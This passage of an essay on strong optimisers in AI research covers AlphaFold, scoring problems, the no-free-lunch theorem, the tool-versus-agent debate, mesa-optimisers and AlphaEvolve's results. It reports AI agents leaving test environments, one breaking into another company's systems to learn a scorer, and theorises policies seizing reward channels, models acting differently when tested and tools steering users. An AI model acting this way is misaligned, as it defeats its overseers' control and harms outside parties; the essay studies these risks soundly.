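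The evidence somewhat favours the commenter over the author. Two decades of faster computers had not solved protein folding, and the method that did relied on data that experimenters had collected one protein at a time since the 1950s. But gradient descent, a general-purpose optimiser, turned that data into a domain model without anyone having to discover a new law of biochemistry or work out the rules of folding by hand. The author had suggested something similar in 2013, though he had in mind only the settings of a chemistry package.

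People on both sides of the argument about speed can therefore cite AlphaFold. An optimiser built a model that specialists had failed to build for decades, and that model used an archive of measured protein structures to predict many more. When *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* was published, experimenters had determined structures for just over 55,000 distinct proteins, while biologists had recorded almost 220 million sequences. The database now holds about 200 million predicted structures. But the optimiser had no data to learn from until the archive existed. The problem also had a ready-made score, the distance between predicted and measured positions, and a contest that nobody could win by memorising old answers. Most questions about how a drug affects a living cell have no such score or contest.

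AI researchers can collect data for modelling their field more easily than biologists can, because their experiments are computer programs. A company can build a dataset from thousands of small training runs, but it can't produce thousands of frontier runs. A model learned from that dataset would therefore have to predict the behaviour of systems much larger than any it had data on.

### Scores that nobody can write

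Even with a perfect domain model, people still have to specify what they want from it. During the 2013 discussion, the author asked Wei Dai what he would do with an extremely powerful optimiser. Wei Dai said he would first build an accurate model of somebody's mind. The optimiser would search through possible neural networks, and an evaluator would run each one and score how closely its behaviour matched records of the person's behaviour, perhaps chat logs. He would then use the model to help design an AI with safe goals.

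The author objected that the winning network would probably just store much of the recorded behaviour. Brains are noisy, so even a faithful copy of a brain would not reproduce the logs exactly. A network that averaged out the noise and encoded the logs would match them better.

Suppose a person answers "yes" to a question 80 per cent of the time, at random, and the log contains 1,000 of these answers. A faithful copy, which answers the same way, will agree with the log on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of them. A network that always says "yes" will agree on 80 per cent, and one that stores the log will agree on all of them. A perfect optimiser for agreement would therefore return the stored log, though a weak one might happen to return something like the faithful copy.

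People can repair this score in two steps. First, they can test each network on answers kept out of the search, so that storing the log no longer helps. The network that always says "yes" still beats the faithful copy by 80 to 68. Second, they can ask each network for a probability instead of an answer, and score it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person said. A network that puts "yes" at 80 per cent then does best on average, and one that is certain of "yes" scores minus infinity the first time the person says "no".

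Developers train language models on a score of this second kind, and the models imitate human writing very well. So the author was right about the score as Wei Dai stated it, but too pessimistic about fitting a network to recorded behaviour in general. Still, each repair needed someone who could see what was wrong with the previous version. Neither repair tests the person's judgement on problems that never appeared in the logs, which is what Wei Dai needed most.

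A research goal such as "find a promising research direction" is harder still. A score based on citations would take years and would partly measure fashion. Expert ratings arrive quickly, but a strong search would optimise for whatever impresses the experts. The most faithful score would be the improvement in AI systems that results from following the direction. But the evaluator would have to carry out the research to compute that score, which was meant to inform the decision about whether to do the research at all. The thought experiment includes a general concession of this kind, that specifying a goal is only worthwhile if it isn't much more work than reaching the goal in some other way.

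One good reply is that an objective gets easier to specify as the domain gets smaller. For example, a paperclip is simple to define inside a basic physics simulator, as a piece of wire bent into a particular shape. Another good reply is that researchers can often break a vague goal into smaller pieces and score some of them.

The other reply is that a better optimiser helps people to write better scores. The author expected them to inspect each result and correct the score, much as the wing's designers do. If each round takes an hour instead of a month, 20 bad drafts take less than a day instead of most of two years. This saves time only on mistakes that people can recognise in the result. Researchers have no exact score for promising directions either, so they rely on taste. A program fitted to their taste might choose about as well as they do and much faster, but to choose better it would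 need evidence that their taste leaves out.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics go further and claim that mathematics rules out a good general-purpose optimiser. They cite a result from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. For any two search methods a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over every possible objective f. Here m is the number of different candidates that the method tests, d is the list of scores it sees, and P is the probability of seeing that list. The theorem assumes a finite number of candidates and of possible scores. If every objective counts equally, all search methods see the same lists equally often, so none does better on average than random guessing. Someone looking for the highest point gains nothing, on this average, by walking uphill instead of downhill.

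An example with three candidates, A, B and C, shows why. Each candidate scores 0 or 1, so there are eight possible objectives. A fixed method tests A and then B. A jumping method also tests A first, then tests B if A scored 1 or skips to C if A scored 0.

| Scores of A, B, C | Fixed method sees | Jumping method sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
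| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Both methods find a 1 in six of the eight cases, and each pair of scores appears twice in both columns. The jumping method does better when only C is good and worse when only B is good. It has no overall advantage because, across all eight objectives, A's score doesn't help predict B's or C's.

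If neighbours tend to have similar scores, so that the two zigzag objectives (0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1) never occur, the fixed method finds a 1 in four of the remaining six cases and the jumping method in five. The jumping method does better because it responds to a low score at A by looking further away, where a 1 is now more likely than next to A.

In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state exactly when all methods tie. For every objective in the set, the set must also contain every objective that gives the same scores to the candidates in a different order, and all of them must be equally likely. The six objectives fail this test because they include 0, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 0 but not 0, 1, 0. Igel and Toussaint think the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to pass it.

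A rough count supports them. There are about a million 20-bit candidates, and 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ ways to label the whole set pass or fail. Evaluators of 1,000 bits or fewer can produce fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of these labellings. Nearly all the objectives in the theorem's average are patternless tables that can only be written down entry by entry, and nobody wants to optimise them.

Wolpert and Macready agree that in practice some problems are more likely than others, but they warn that this structure helps only if the search method reflects it. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that anyone who claims a method works well is assuming that some problems are more likely than others. If every such assumption is given equal weight, all methods again perform equally well on average.

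That logic is correct, but people have evidence about which problems the world contains. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found that real datasets from many fields compress far better than random ones would. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays, into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks picked up real patterns, even though the tables had no spatial layout. These experiments concern learning, not search, and a network that does better than chance on flight delays may still do worse than one designed for them. But the results suggest that a preference for simple patterns is useful in very different fields.

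*When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) argues that researchers have already adapted their general methods to the problems people care about by keeping what worked. The theorems allow one method to beat random search on delivery routes, logic puzzles and every other practical problem, so long as it does worse on objectives that interest nobody. McDermott doesn't claim that such a method exists, and thinks that such a claim would need extraordinary evidence.

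The theorem also covers only methods that learn about an objective by testing candidates. It doesn't apply to an adjoint solver, which uses the equations behind the score, or to methods that receive the evaluator's code, as Opt does and a language model can. So it doesn't prove that general optimisers must fail. Sceptics about speed can still use it, along with the example of AlphaFold, to argue that a search beats guessing only by using information about the problem, which somebody or something has to supply.

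### What the position predicts

If models and objectives set the pace, strong optimisers should bring large gains wherever a good score is quick to compute. Most sceptics can accept dramatic progress on kernels and formal proofs, which have exact scores. Gains on training recipes should depend on how well small runs predict large ones. Optimisers should help little with choosing what to study, or with noticing that a popular test no longer measures anything useful. The effect on AI research as a whole would then depend on how researchers divide their time among these tasks.

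The position also implies that progress will be uneven. A field may make little progress for years while people collect measurements and agree on a test, and then advance very quickly, as protein structure prediction did between 2016 and 2020. Large gains from optimisers where no good score exists would weaken the position, for example if research directions chosen by a program regularly turned out better than those that experienced researchers preferred.

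## Whether an optimiser stays a tool or comes to act in the world

A wing optimiser changes numbers in a computer's memory, and no real wing improves until people build the shape it finds. In a 2012 online discussion, one contributor argued that many fears about powerful optimisers come from forgetting this. According to the contributor, people imagine a program that improves a wing by running a fluid simulator a huge number of times, then confuse the simulator with the air and imagine a program that sets out to improve wings in the real world. Such a program would need a model of the world whose symbols correspond to physical things, and some way to get its designs built.

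Another person in the discussion had described an optimiser as a process that changes its environment to reach a fixed result. The contributor objected that this description assumes the danger it is supposed to establish. It fits a hypothetical AI that takes over the world, but not circuit-design software, which leaves its environment alone, or evolution, which has no result fixed in advance. Better search can even reduce a program's impact. If two programs have the same goals, which include disturbing the world as little as possible, the faster one can examine more plans, so it finds plans that cause less disturbance.

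In *Two senses of “optimizer”*, Joar Skalse (2019) separates two meanings of the word. In one sense, an optimiser solves a computational problem, as SLSQP does for wings. In the other, it steers its surroundings towards some outcome. A system can do either without the other. A simple learning agent might keep a table of which action has worked best in each situation. It steers its surroundings without running a search. Skalse also compares a computer that solves equations very quickly with one that solves them and tries to stop people from switching it off. The first may well be the better solver.

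### Karnofsky's tool and Tallinn's loop

If a system can fit one meaning without the other, developers might be able to build a very capable AI that only solves problems. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put this idea to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who feared a disaster from advanced AI. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed a few lines of pseudo-code by Karnofsky. The program turns its user's request into a score. It goes through a fixed list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, and keeps the action whose outcome scores highest. The last line reports that action.

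*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, turned this into a general distinction between tools and agents. Both can start by calculating the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences of A and some alternatives, while an agent carries out A. Developers can choose which kind of system to build if they can separate the calculation from what follows it.

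His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The score does not depend on whether the driver follows the route, so misleading the driver would not raise it.

Karnofsky also considered the objection that a program would have to act to gather data. He replied that a tool treats its data as fixed and can recommend collecting more. He also disagreed that a program that improves itself must become an agent. He thought developers could run the self-improvement process for a set number of rounds and get a better tool at the end.

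In the emails, Karnofsky agreed that a tool of this kind would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about somebody using it to take control of the world than about the program itself.

Tallinn thought the arrangement was unstable. Somebody could connect the tool to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. The tool would still only be answering questions, but the two together would be an agent. Karnofsky accepted that adding such a program would probably be easy, but he doubted that anyone sensible would want to, since the owner could ask for a design or a plan and keep control of what happened next.

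Much of their disagreement was therefore about how people would use the software. Karnofsky's distinction applies to software and its users together, and a user can change that arrangement with a few lines of code. It is reasonable to call the optimiser a tool, but we can't infer from this how long people will use it as one.

### The late-arrival argument

Wei Dai had asked whether people would be tempted to join model-building and optimisation in a closed loop. In a more ambitious reply, the writer who proposed the 2013 thought experiment about curing cancer argued that agents built this way would arrive late and bring no new ability to solve problems. They would think using model-building and optimising programs that other people already used for their own work. The parts that made them agents would add goals without making them any better at, say, designing drugs.

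The author compared the agent to a perfectly selfish child with an IQ of 100, born into a society of specialists who are all very good at their jobs. Such a child would give nobody much reason to worry. The agent's builders would also face problems that a drug designer could ignore. Their system would have to represent itself in its own model without damaging itself or setting its reward to the maximum. It would also have to plan to use outside computers whose results it couldn't predict without running them.

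Another participant suggested a goal that avoids having to define human wishes. An AI could try to prove a theorem, using outside resources if they help. The author replied that the goal would have to refer to something in the model, such as a proof checker that reports "valid", and the easiest way to get that report might be to tamper with the checker. A model of the whole outside world would also take an enormous amount of computing, so any sensible developer would shrink it, which would make the search much faster and remove most of the unwanted plans.

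A third participant noticed that the AI might not stop even after it found a correct proof, because its hardware could be faulty and it could never be certain that the checker had worked. Suppose one checker leaves a one-in-a-million chance of error, and a second, independent checker cuts this to one in a trillion. The expected score rises from 0.999999 to 0.999999999999. A maximiser with no other objective would build the second checker for even this tiny gain, then a third. An AI scored on states of the world may therefore never stop, whereas one scored on strings of symbols stops searching as soon as it finds a valid proof.

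The author was right that small models usually make searches faster, which is why wing simulators leave out factories and governments. The comparison with the child is weaker. It assumes that the agent has no advantage in speed or numbers, but people would worry about a selfish person of average intelligence who could make 10,000 copies of himself and work without sleep. It also assumes that everybody else already has equally good tools, but Karnofsky expected that the first reckless owner of a very strong tool would probably win control before anyone else could respond.

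### What people would have to add

To turn a wing optimiser into a system that pursues goals in the world, people would need to add four things:

- a model that covers the relevant parts of the world, including the system itself;
- an objective that scores states of that world;
- a channel through which the system can act, such as motors, money or an internet connection;
- a loop in which it acts, observes the result and chooses again.

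The DAFoam wing model represents a wing and the air around it, but no computer, power supply or designer. No search inside that model, however strong, can find a plan to protect its own power supply, because no setting of the 200 wing parameters describes such a plan.

Christiano shows that a strong optimiser could do much of this work itself. People would first record data from many sensors, including a channel that carries a reward. They would then call Opt, the imaginary box that returns the highest-scoring string of bits, twice:

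M = Opt(U₁), where U₁(m) measures how well program m predicts the recorded data

π = Opt(U₂), where U₂(p) is the reward that policy p earns when it interacts with M

The first call to the optimiser produces the domain model, so nobody has to write one by hand, which sceptics expected to be the slowest step. The second call produces a policy suited to that model. A policy is a program that receives sensor readings and chooses actions, and the reward channel supplies its objective. Because the policy chooses a new action after each reading, running it creates a loop of sensing and acting, and people only have to connect its output to something that can act. If the model and the policy are each a million bits long, the two calls need two million evaluations in total.

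Christiano warns that, with a long time horizon and a reward channel that is hard to influence, such a system may competently acquire influence in order to get more reward. A commenter under his post expected it to try to seize the reward channel. An example with invented numbers shows why the horizon matters. Suppose one policy does the intended work and scores 1 point a day. Another scores nothing for 100 days while it gains control of the reward meter, then records 10 points a day. After 50 days the first policy has 50 points and the second has none, but after 1,000 days the first has 1,000 and the second has 9,000. Opt would return the second policy for any horizon longer than 111 days, even without a separate desire for power.

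However, this assumes that M correctly predicts what happens when somebody interferes with the meter. If the recorded data contain no such attempt, they provide little basis for predicting its outcome. The counting argument for short programs fails when new cases come from a different source, and a policy that acts in new ways creates such cases. The second call might therefore find a policy that achieves nothing in the world but earns a huge reward in M because of M's errors, just as an optimiser can choose a bad wing design because of an error in a turbulence model. The first agents built this way might be clumsy, but M would improve in the areas where the policy had failed if people kept adding the results to the data and calling Opt again.

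Careful developers would have a harder problem than careless ones. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, a commenter pointed out that building an unsafe agent is at most an NP problem, so Opt can help with it directly. A safe agent has to behave acceptably under every condition. Designing one therefore has the same nested form as finding the wing or training method with the best worst case, and one call to Opt can't solve a problem of that form. Christiano replied that NP also contains problems nobody can solve, so the nested problem need not be harder in practice. But anyone who had Opt could solve NP problems at once, which would give a careless developer a head start.

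### Goals inside the search

Tallinn's loop and Christiano's construction both need somebody to build an agent on purpose. Some critics think that a sufficiently powerful question-answering system would have to pursue goals even if nobody gave it any.

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues that such a system needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose what information to acquire, which methods to try and which reply to give. A person who looks at a watch and answers "7:30" doesn't notice having a goal, but the answer depends on a brain that evolution shaped and a watch that somebody chose to buy. Useful answers to very hard questions are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so a process that finds one must be optimising powerfully for something.

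He also considers telling the system to have no effect on the world except through its answers, with an infinite penalty for any other effect. But every computer has other effects. For example, a spinning hard drive exerts a slight gravitational pull on objects outside the room. If every option therefore scored minus infinity, the system would have no reason under this rule to prefer one to another. A more practical rule would have to define which effects count, which Yudkowsky considers a serious problem in itself. He doesn't claim that a safe question-answering system is impossible.

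Nick Bostrom makes a related argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Skalse quotes. A sophisticated search may plan its own work, including where to look first and how to use its computing power. While looking for a plan that makes success more likely, it might find one that starts by taking over more computers and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt the work.

Skalse replies that Bostrom moves from one meaning of "optimiser" to the other without explaining how. A program can control its own calculation very well without choosing its output for the effect it will have on the outside world. SLSQP, for example, calculates which wing to test next from the scores and slopes it has received, and it has no representation of the computer it runs on. Skalse thinks parts of Yudkowsky's essay may blur the same distinction.

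Several people disagreed in the discussion that followed. One argued that every optimiser already acts on its environment because it runs on a physical computer, and that only engineering keeps the effects small. Another replied that a program which warms the room as it runs isn't steering the room towards anything. A brute-force search for the shortest route through a list of towns can run on a computer of any size without choosing a route for its effect on the computer's surroundings.

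Bostrom's worry applies, for example, to an optimiser that looks for the program that will produce an answer soonest and tests programs by running them. One program might make the computer's circuits emit radio signals, use them to reach a nearby wireless router, steal money and order faster hardware. If that produced the answer sooner, the optimiser would select it. The commenter who proposed this example also suggested estimating the running time with a fixed formula instead of measuring it on a clock, so that extra hardware would give a program no advantage.

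The 2012 proposal by jacobt already included a version of this repair, since it penalised each optimiser for the computing steps it used rather than the seconds it took. Engineers usually time kernels in seconds on a real chip, because they care about actual speed. That score depends on a physical machine, so the evaluator has to limit what a candidate can do while it runs. A kernel with no network connection and no access to the clock has very few ways to reduce its measured time other than doing the calculation faster.

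Besides a strong search, Bostrom's example therefore requires that the search space include actions outside the calculation and that something reward the search for the results of those actions. A system that writes and runs arbitrary programs could meet both conditions by accident, but a wing optimiser could do so only if somebody greatly enlarged its search space.

### Answers that influence their readers

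Karnofsky's tool ends by reporting its answer, and people respond to the report. Yudkowsky argued in a 2012 reply that much of the difficulty is hidden in this last step. A full explanation of why the chess program Deep Blue chose a good move would be a tree of billions of positions. If an advanced system proposed a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people might be unable to check that the protein folds as predicted. Users would soon ask for answers that people can understand, and the developers would have to include human understanding in the score.

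A strong search could then exploit the reader as well as the problem. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from another participant, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports with great confidence that the patient will soon die. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which removes the disease at no cost. The report could be completely accurate, but the system would have scored it by predicting the patient's reaction.

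*What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent", if we taboo the words?* replies that the system in this example already has the structure of an agent. A tool would tend to find the answer in one process and decide how to present it in another, so that the presentation wouldn't be chosen to make the answer come true. For example, developers could select a treatment by its predicted medical effect, then have a separate program explain it, scored only on whether the explanation is accurate and complete. The reply's author concedes, however, that the more precisely they specify what a tool is, the less confident they become that nearly all powerful AI systems will be tools.

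That separation would not remove every influence. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that looks for the best plan within its owner's resources. The tool is itself one of those resources, and may be the most capable one, so the best plan might be to let it act directly. *Tools versus agents* makes a similar point about supervision. If plans work better when the tool oversees them, it will rate those plans more highly and so keep recommending its own use, even though it has no preference about its future.

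Both arguments apply only if the model includes the tool. Developers could leave the tool out, or forbid plans that use it again, but they would then miss some good plans. A search for drugs that uses a model of cells already leaves the tool out. A system that plans how a company should spend next year's research budget would be harder to restrict, because the company's AI tools would be among the most important things the company could spend the money on.

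A tool can also affect the world through its users without any deception. Gwern notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a huge number of drivers follow Google Maps' directions. Those drivers change the traffic, which can make an area more congested for everyone even if the software chose each route to benefit the individual driver. The new traffic then becomes data for later directions, creating a feedback loop even though the software doesn't steer the cars.

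### Why developers build agents anyway

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on technology and statistics, also argues against relying on tools. People want results more than advice, and anyone who keeps a person in the loop may lose to a competitor who doesn't. Gwern points out that if a person accounts for half the time each financial trade takes, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the speed of trading.

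Developers have built cars that follow computed routes without a driver, although Karnofsky thought in 2011 that connecting Google Maps to a car was neither easy nor tempting. Yudkowsky objected in 2012 that most software already acts without asking, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture. People notice the software that displays suggestions because that is the software they look at.

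How much human involvement slows a search depends on how often people have to intervene. Suppose a search tests 10,000 candidates at one minute each, which takes about a week. If a researcher spends a minute approving every candidate, the search takes twice as long. If the researcher reviews only the winner, the review adds just one minute. Wing designers already review only the winner, so speed gives them little reason to replace their tool with an agent.

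Approving every decision is harder in work where each step depends on the last result. An agent running a research project might make 500 decisions in a week. At 15 minutes each, approving them would take 125 hours, more than three full-time people could provide. Developers would then be tempted to review only some decisions or approve them without much thought. Gwern describes how this happened in advanced chess, where people and programs play together. People originally chose most moves and used programs to catch mistakes. By around 2007, human mistakes, sometimes simple misclicks, were increasingly deciding games.

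Gwern also disputes the claim that agents add no problem-solving power. A system that can act can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next and when to stop. A medical trial that adapts to its early results can often finish with far fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it can do anything a tool can, and the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless.

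Gwern's argument is the best answer to the late-arrival argument, but it defines action broadly. Its examples include a neural network that concentrates on part of an image, a training method that adjusts its own step size and a program that selects examples from an existing dataset. Bayesian optimisation also chooses its next experiment, but it remains a wing optimiser when those experiments take place inside a flow simulator. All these methods can benefit from making choices without gaining any power outside the computer.

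An optimiser gains most from acting in the world when the information it lacks has to be collected there. An agent with a laboratory can run an experiment to settle a question, while a tool has to wait for people to run it. But defenders of tools can point out that language models get most of their knowledge by learning to predict a fixed body of text, before anyone turns them into agents. Gwern is less reassured by this, because much of that text records people pursuing goals, and GPT-3, an early large language model trained only to predict text, could already imitate agents well.

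Under Eric Drexler's proposal for many narrow AI services, people could use agents for some jobs and tools for others. Being able to act is much more useful for a service that manages an entire research project, with hundreds of decisions and shared computers, than for one that improves kernels and has little need to send emails. Developers will therefore probably feel the most pressure to build agents for the parts of research they most want to stop supervising.

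### Searches that return optimisers

A developer who searches over programs can also produce an agent unintentionally. The search may find what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself optimises, possibly towards a different objective from the search's.

Suppose developers want a short program that can find the way out of a million different mazes. Storing a route for every maze would make the program very long. A program that searches for a route in whatever maze it receives could be much shorter, and could also solve mazes outside the original set. An optimiser that rewards success and short code would therefore tend to return a program that searches. The same preference for short programs made Opt look useful for learning.

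Now suppose that every exit in those mazes is green. A program that looks for exits and one that looks for green objects would score equally well, so the optimiser could produce either and fully meet its objective. If it produces the second, and people later use that program in a building with green cupboard doors, the program may plan an efficient route to a cupboard instead of an exit.

A commenter under Skalse's essay used this to reconcile the two meanings of "optimiser". A program that solves computational problems will not generally turn itself into an agent, but training can turn it into one by making changes that improve its score. The commenter expected many models to develop an internal search early in training and to become agents later. A wrong objective could cause trouble before then, because even a program that only returns answers can search competently for the wrong thing.

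Restricting the search space is a strong defence where it is possible, because a wing, a chip layout or a list of training settings cannot contain a hidden search. The defence doesn't work for neural networks, which are the main product of AI research. It is also only partly effective for training settings, because the model they produce could itself be an optimiser (a mesa-optimiser).

Christiano hopes to catch such models by using Opt to search for inputs on which they behave badly. This requires a program that can recognise bad behaviour on a given input. A commenter worried that a model might behave differently when it recognises a test, and doubted that anyone could write a program to identify bad behaviour in general. Christiano replied that a model that behaves well on every input is acceptable whatever its reasons, and that people who can't recognise bad behaviour would already have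 failed to specify what they wanted.

That reply is persuasive if the search is perfect and the evaluator is good. An ordinary search, however, can fail to find a bad input even when one exists. The difficulty sceptics raise about research goals also applies here, because "behaves badly" is much harder to score than a kernel's running time. Even so, a returned program needs access to something before it can do harm outside the computer. A mistaken internal objective is much less dangerous in a program used to predict protein shapes than in one given its developers' passwords.

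### Agents trained to score well

Automated discovery has recently moved towards the second case. Earlier systems often ran a fixed loop in which a language model proposed candidates and a separate program scored them. Developers now also use agents that choose their own next step, run code and use the internet. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI systems to be more effective also tends to make them more driven. Its examples include o1, an OpenAI model that left its test environment to fix broken tests.

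In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into another company's systems. METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

This incident is good evidence that agents trained to score well can target the scoring process itself when they can reach it. Neither Karnofsky's separation of calculating from acting nor the small model of a wing simulator offered protection here, because the developers had built agents and given them ways to act. The incident also counts against the expectation that such systems would arrive too late to matter. It is weaker evidence that high-scoring agents generally seek power, because finding out how a scorer works is a much narrower aim, and METR had to infer that aim from the agents' actions.

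The incident is not evidence that a pure function maximiser would behave the same way. The agents had learned from large amounts of human writing about computers and tests, and they could observe the results of one action before choosing another. SLSQP has neither that knowledge nor that loop of action and observation. The agents also had both training for high scores and access provided by developers, so the incident does not show how much each contributed to their behaviour.

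An agent that runs AI experiments might call the optimiser SLSQP to choose the settings for a training run, as an engineer would. SLSQP would return a list of numbers and stop, and the agent would decide whether to start the run, change the score or look for more computing power. To find out what could go wrong, a laboratory would have to examine the agent's permissions, because the optimiser behaves the same way whoever calls it.

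## Results where the score is exact: code, schedules, chips and proofs

Even sceptics expect strong optimisers to bring large gains on program code, because a computer can quickly test whether a program is fast and correct. Google has published results from using a search system, AlphaEvolve, on the software, schedules and chips behind its own AI models.

### How AlphaEvolve works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines language models with an evolutionary search over programs. One of the system's first tasks was to improve Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if half its processors are idle, so poor assignments waste capacity.

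Engineers first supply a working program and mark the lines that the search may change. For Borg, the search started from the existing rule for ranking machines. The engineers also write the evaluator, which for Borg was a simulator of the data centres that used records of past workloads.

AlphaEvolve then picks an earlier program from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with a few others, their scores and any background the engineers want to add. A language model writes an edit, giving a passage from the current code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluator on the new program, starting with easy tests to limit the computing wasted on faulty programs. The new program and its score go into the database, and the cycle repeats. The database also keeps some weaker programs that work in different ways, because a search that keeps only the best program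 can get stuck.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics, compares the language model's edits to mutation. The model was trained on human code, so it proposes edits that a programmer might try, whereas natural mutation is blind. Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out how much each contributes. The results got clearly worse when the model always received the original program instead of earlier improvements, and also when they used only a single small model, so the search needed both good proposals and a way to build on the best of them.

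For Borg, the search returned a rule only a few lines long. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's priority is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favours the machine with the highest priority. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more when they differ. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, because the job would use half of each. A machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free scores −5.8. The job would leave it with 2 processors and 72 gigabytes, and much of that memory might then sit unused for lack of processors.

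### Savings on Google's own AI work

Google tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then installed it across all its data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources on average. The search used a simulator's score as a proxy, but measurements on the real machines confirmed it. The risk was also small, because Borg applies the rule only to machines it has already found able to run the job. A bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine without enough memory.

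In a second project, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. The kernel splits each large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that chooses the tile size, and the evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs, the chips that Google designs for AI. Engineers used half of a collection of realistic matrix shapes for the search and kept the other half to test the winning rule. With the new rule, the kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average than with the rule that experts had written, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

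Those two figures imply that the kernel took up about 5 per cent of training time, so speeding it up could not have saved more than that. How much a 1 per cent saving speeds up AI progress depends on how such gains combine.

The third project was FlashAttention, a kernel for the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimised and that engineers don't normally touch. Novikov and colleagues report a speed-up of 32 per cent. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives "up to" 32.5 per cent. The speed-up applies to one configuration of one model, which Google was running for users on graphics processors (GPUs), so it doesn't show that training got faster. AlphaEvolve also made the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs 15 per cent faster.

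In a fourth result, AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked without them. This is less impressive than it sounds because, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge, the software that later turns the design into a physical circuit had independently found the same improvement.

Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate, even though the search is strong and the score is nearly ideal. One reason is that experts had already spent years on this code. The saving in engineers' time is more striking. The technical paper says that tuning the kernel used to take engineers several months and now takes days of automated experiments. The announcement says it used to take weeks, so the ratio is uncertain, but either saving would free some of the people who build Gemini for other work.

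All these figures come from Google, and nobody outside the company can check them because the workloads, the TPUs and the Gemini training code are private. The 0.7 per cent figure is the most convincing, since Google measured it after using the rule across its data centres. The 1 per cent figure is harder to assess because Google doesn't explain in the paper how it measured total training time.

### Matrix multiplication and other mathematics

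Google has put AlphaEvolve's mathematical results online, where outsiders can check them. The best known concerns matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing in a neural network. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices by the school method takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they did not work block by block on larger matrices, where repeated use increases the saving.

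AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by improving a gradient-descent program that searches for such methods. Engineers supplied a standard version to start from. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it found. After 15 changes, the program included new ways to add noise and to push its numbers towards whole and half values, so that rounding them gave an exact method. This is a small example of an optimiser improving an optimiser, which jacobt proposed in 2012. However, the improved program only looks for ways to multiply matrices, and nobody used it to improve AlphaEvolve itself.

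The number of multiplications is an exact score if the goal is to find the fewest needed, but only a proxy if the goal is faster training. Each time the method divides a matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, it uses 48 multiplications where Strassen's method uses 49. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, six rounds of division reduce the total by about 12 per cent. Extra additions and data movement could easily cancel that saving on a real chip.

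Earlier systems from the same company were more specialised. AlphaTensor (2022) searched only for matrix multiplication methods. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. AlphaDev (2023) searched for short sequences of machine instructions that sort small lists, and programmers added some of its routines to a widely used C++ library. FunSearch (2023) was the first of the three to use a language model. It could change one Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals. Larger language models did not improve its results. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language, needs only thousands of proposals, and performs better with better language models.

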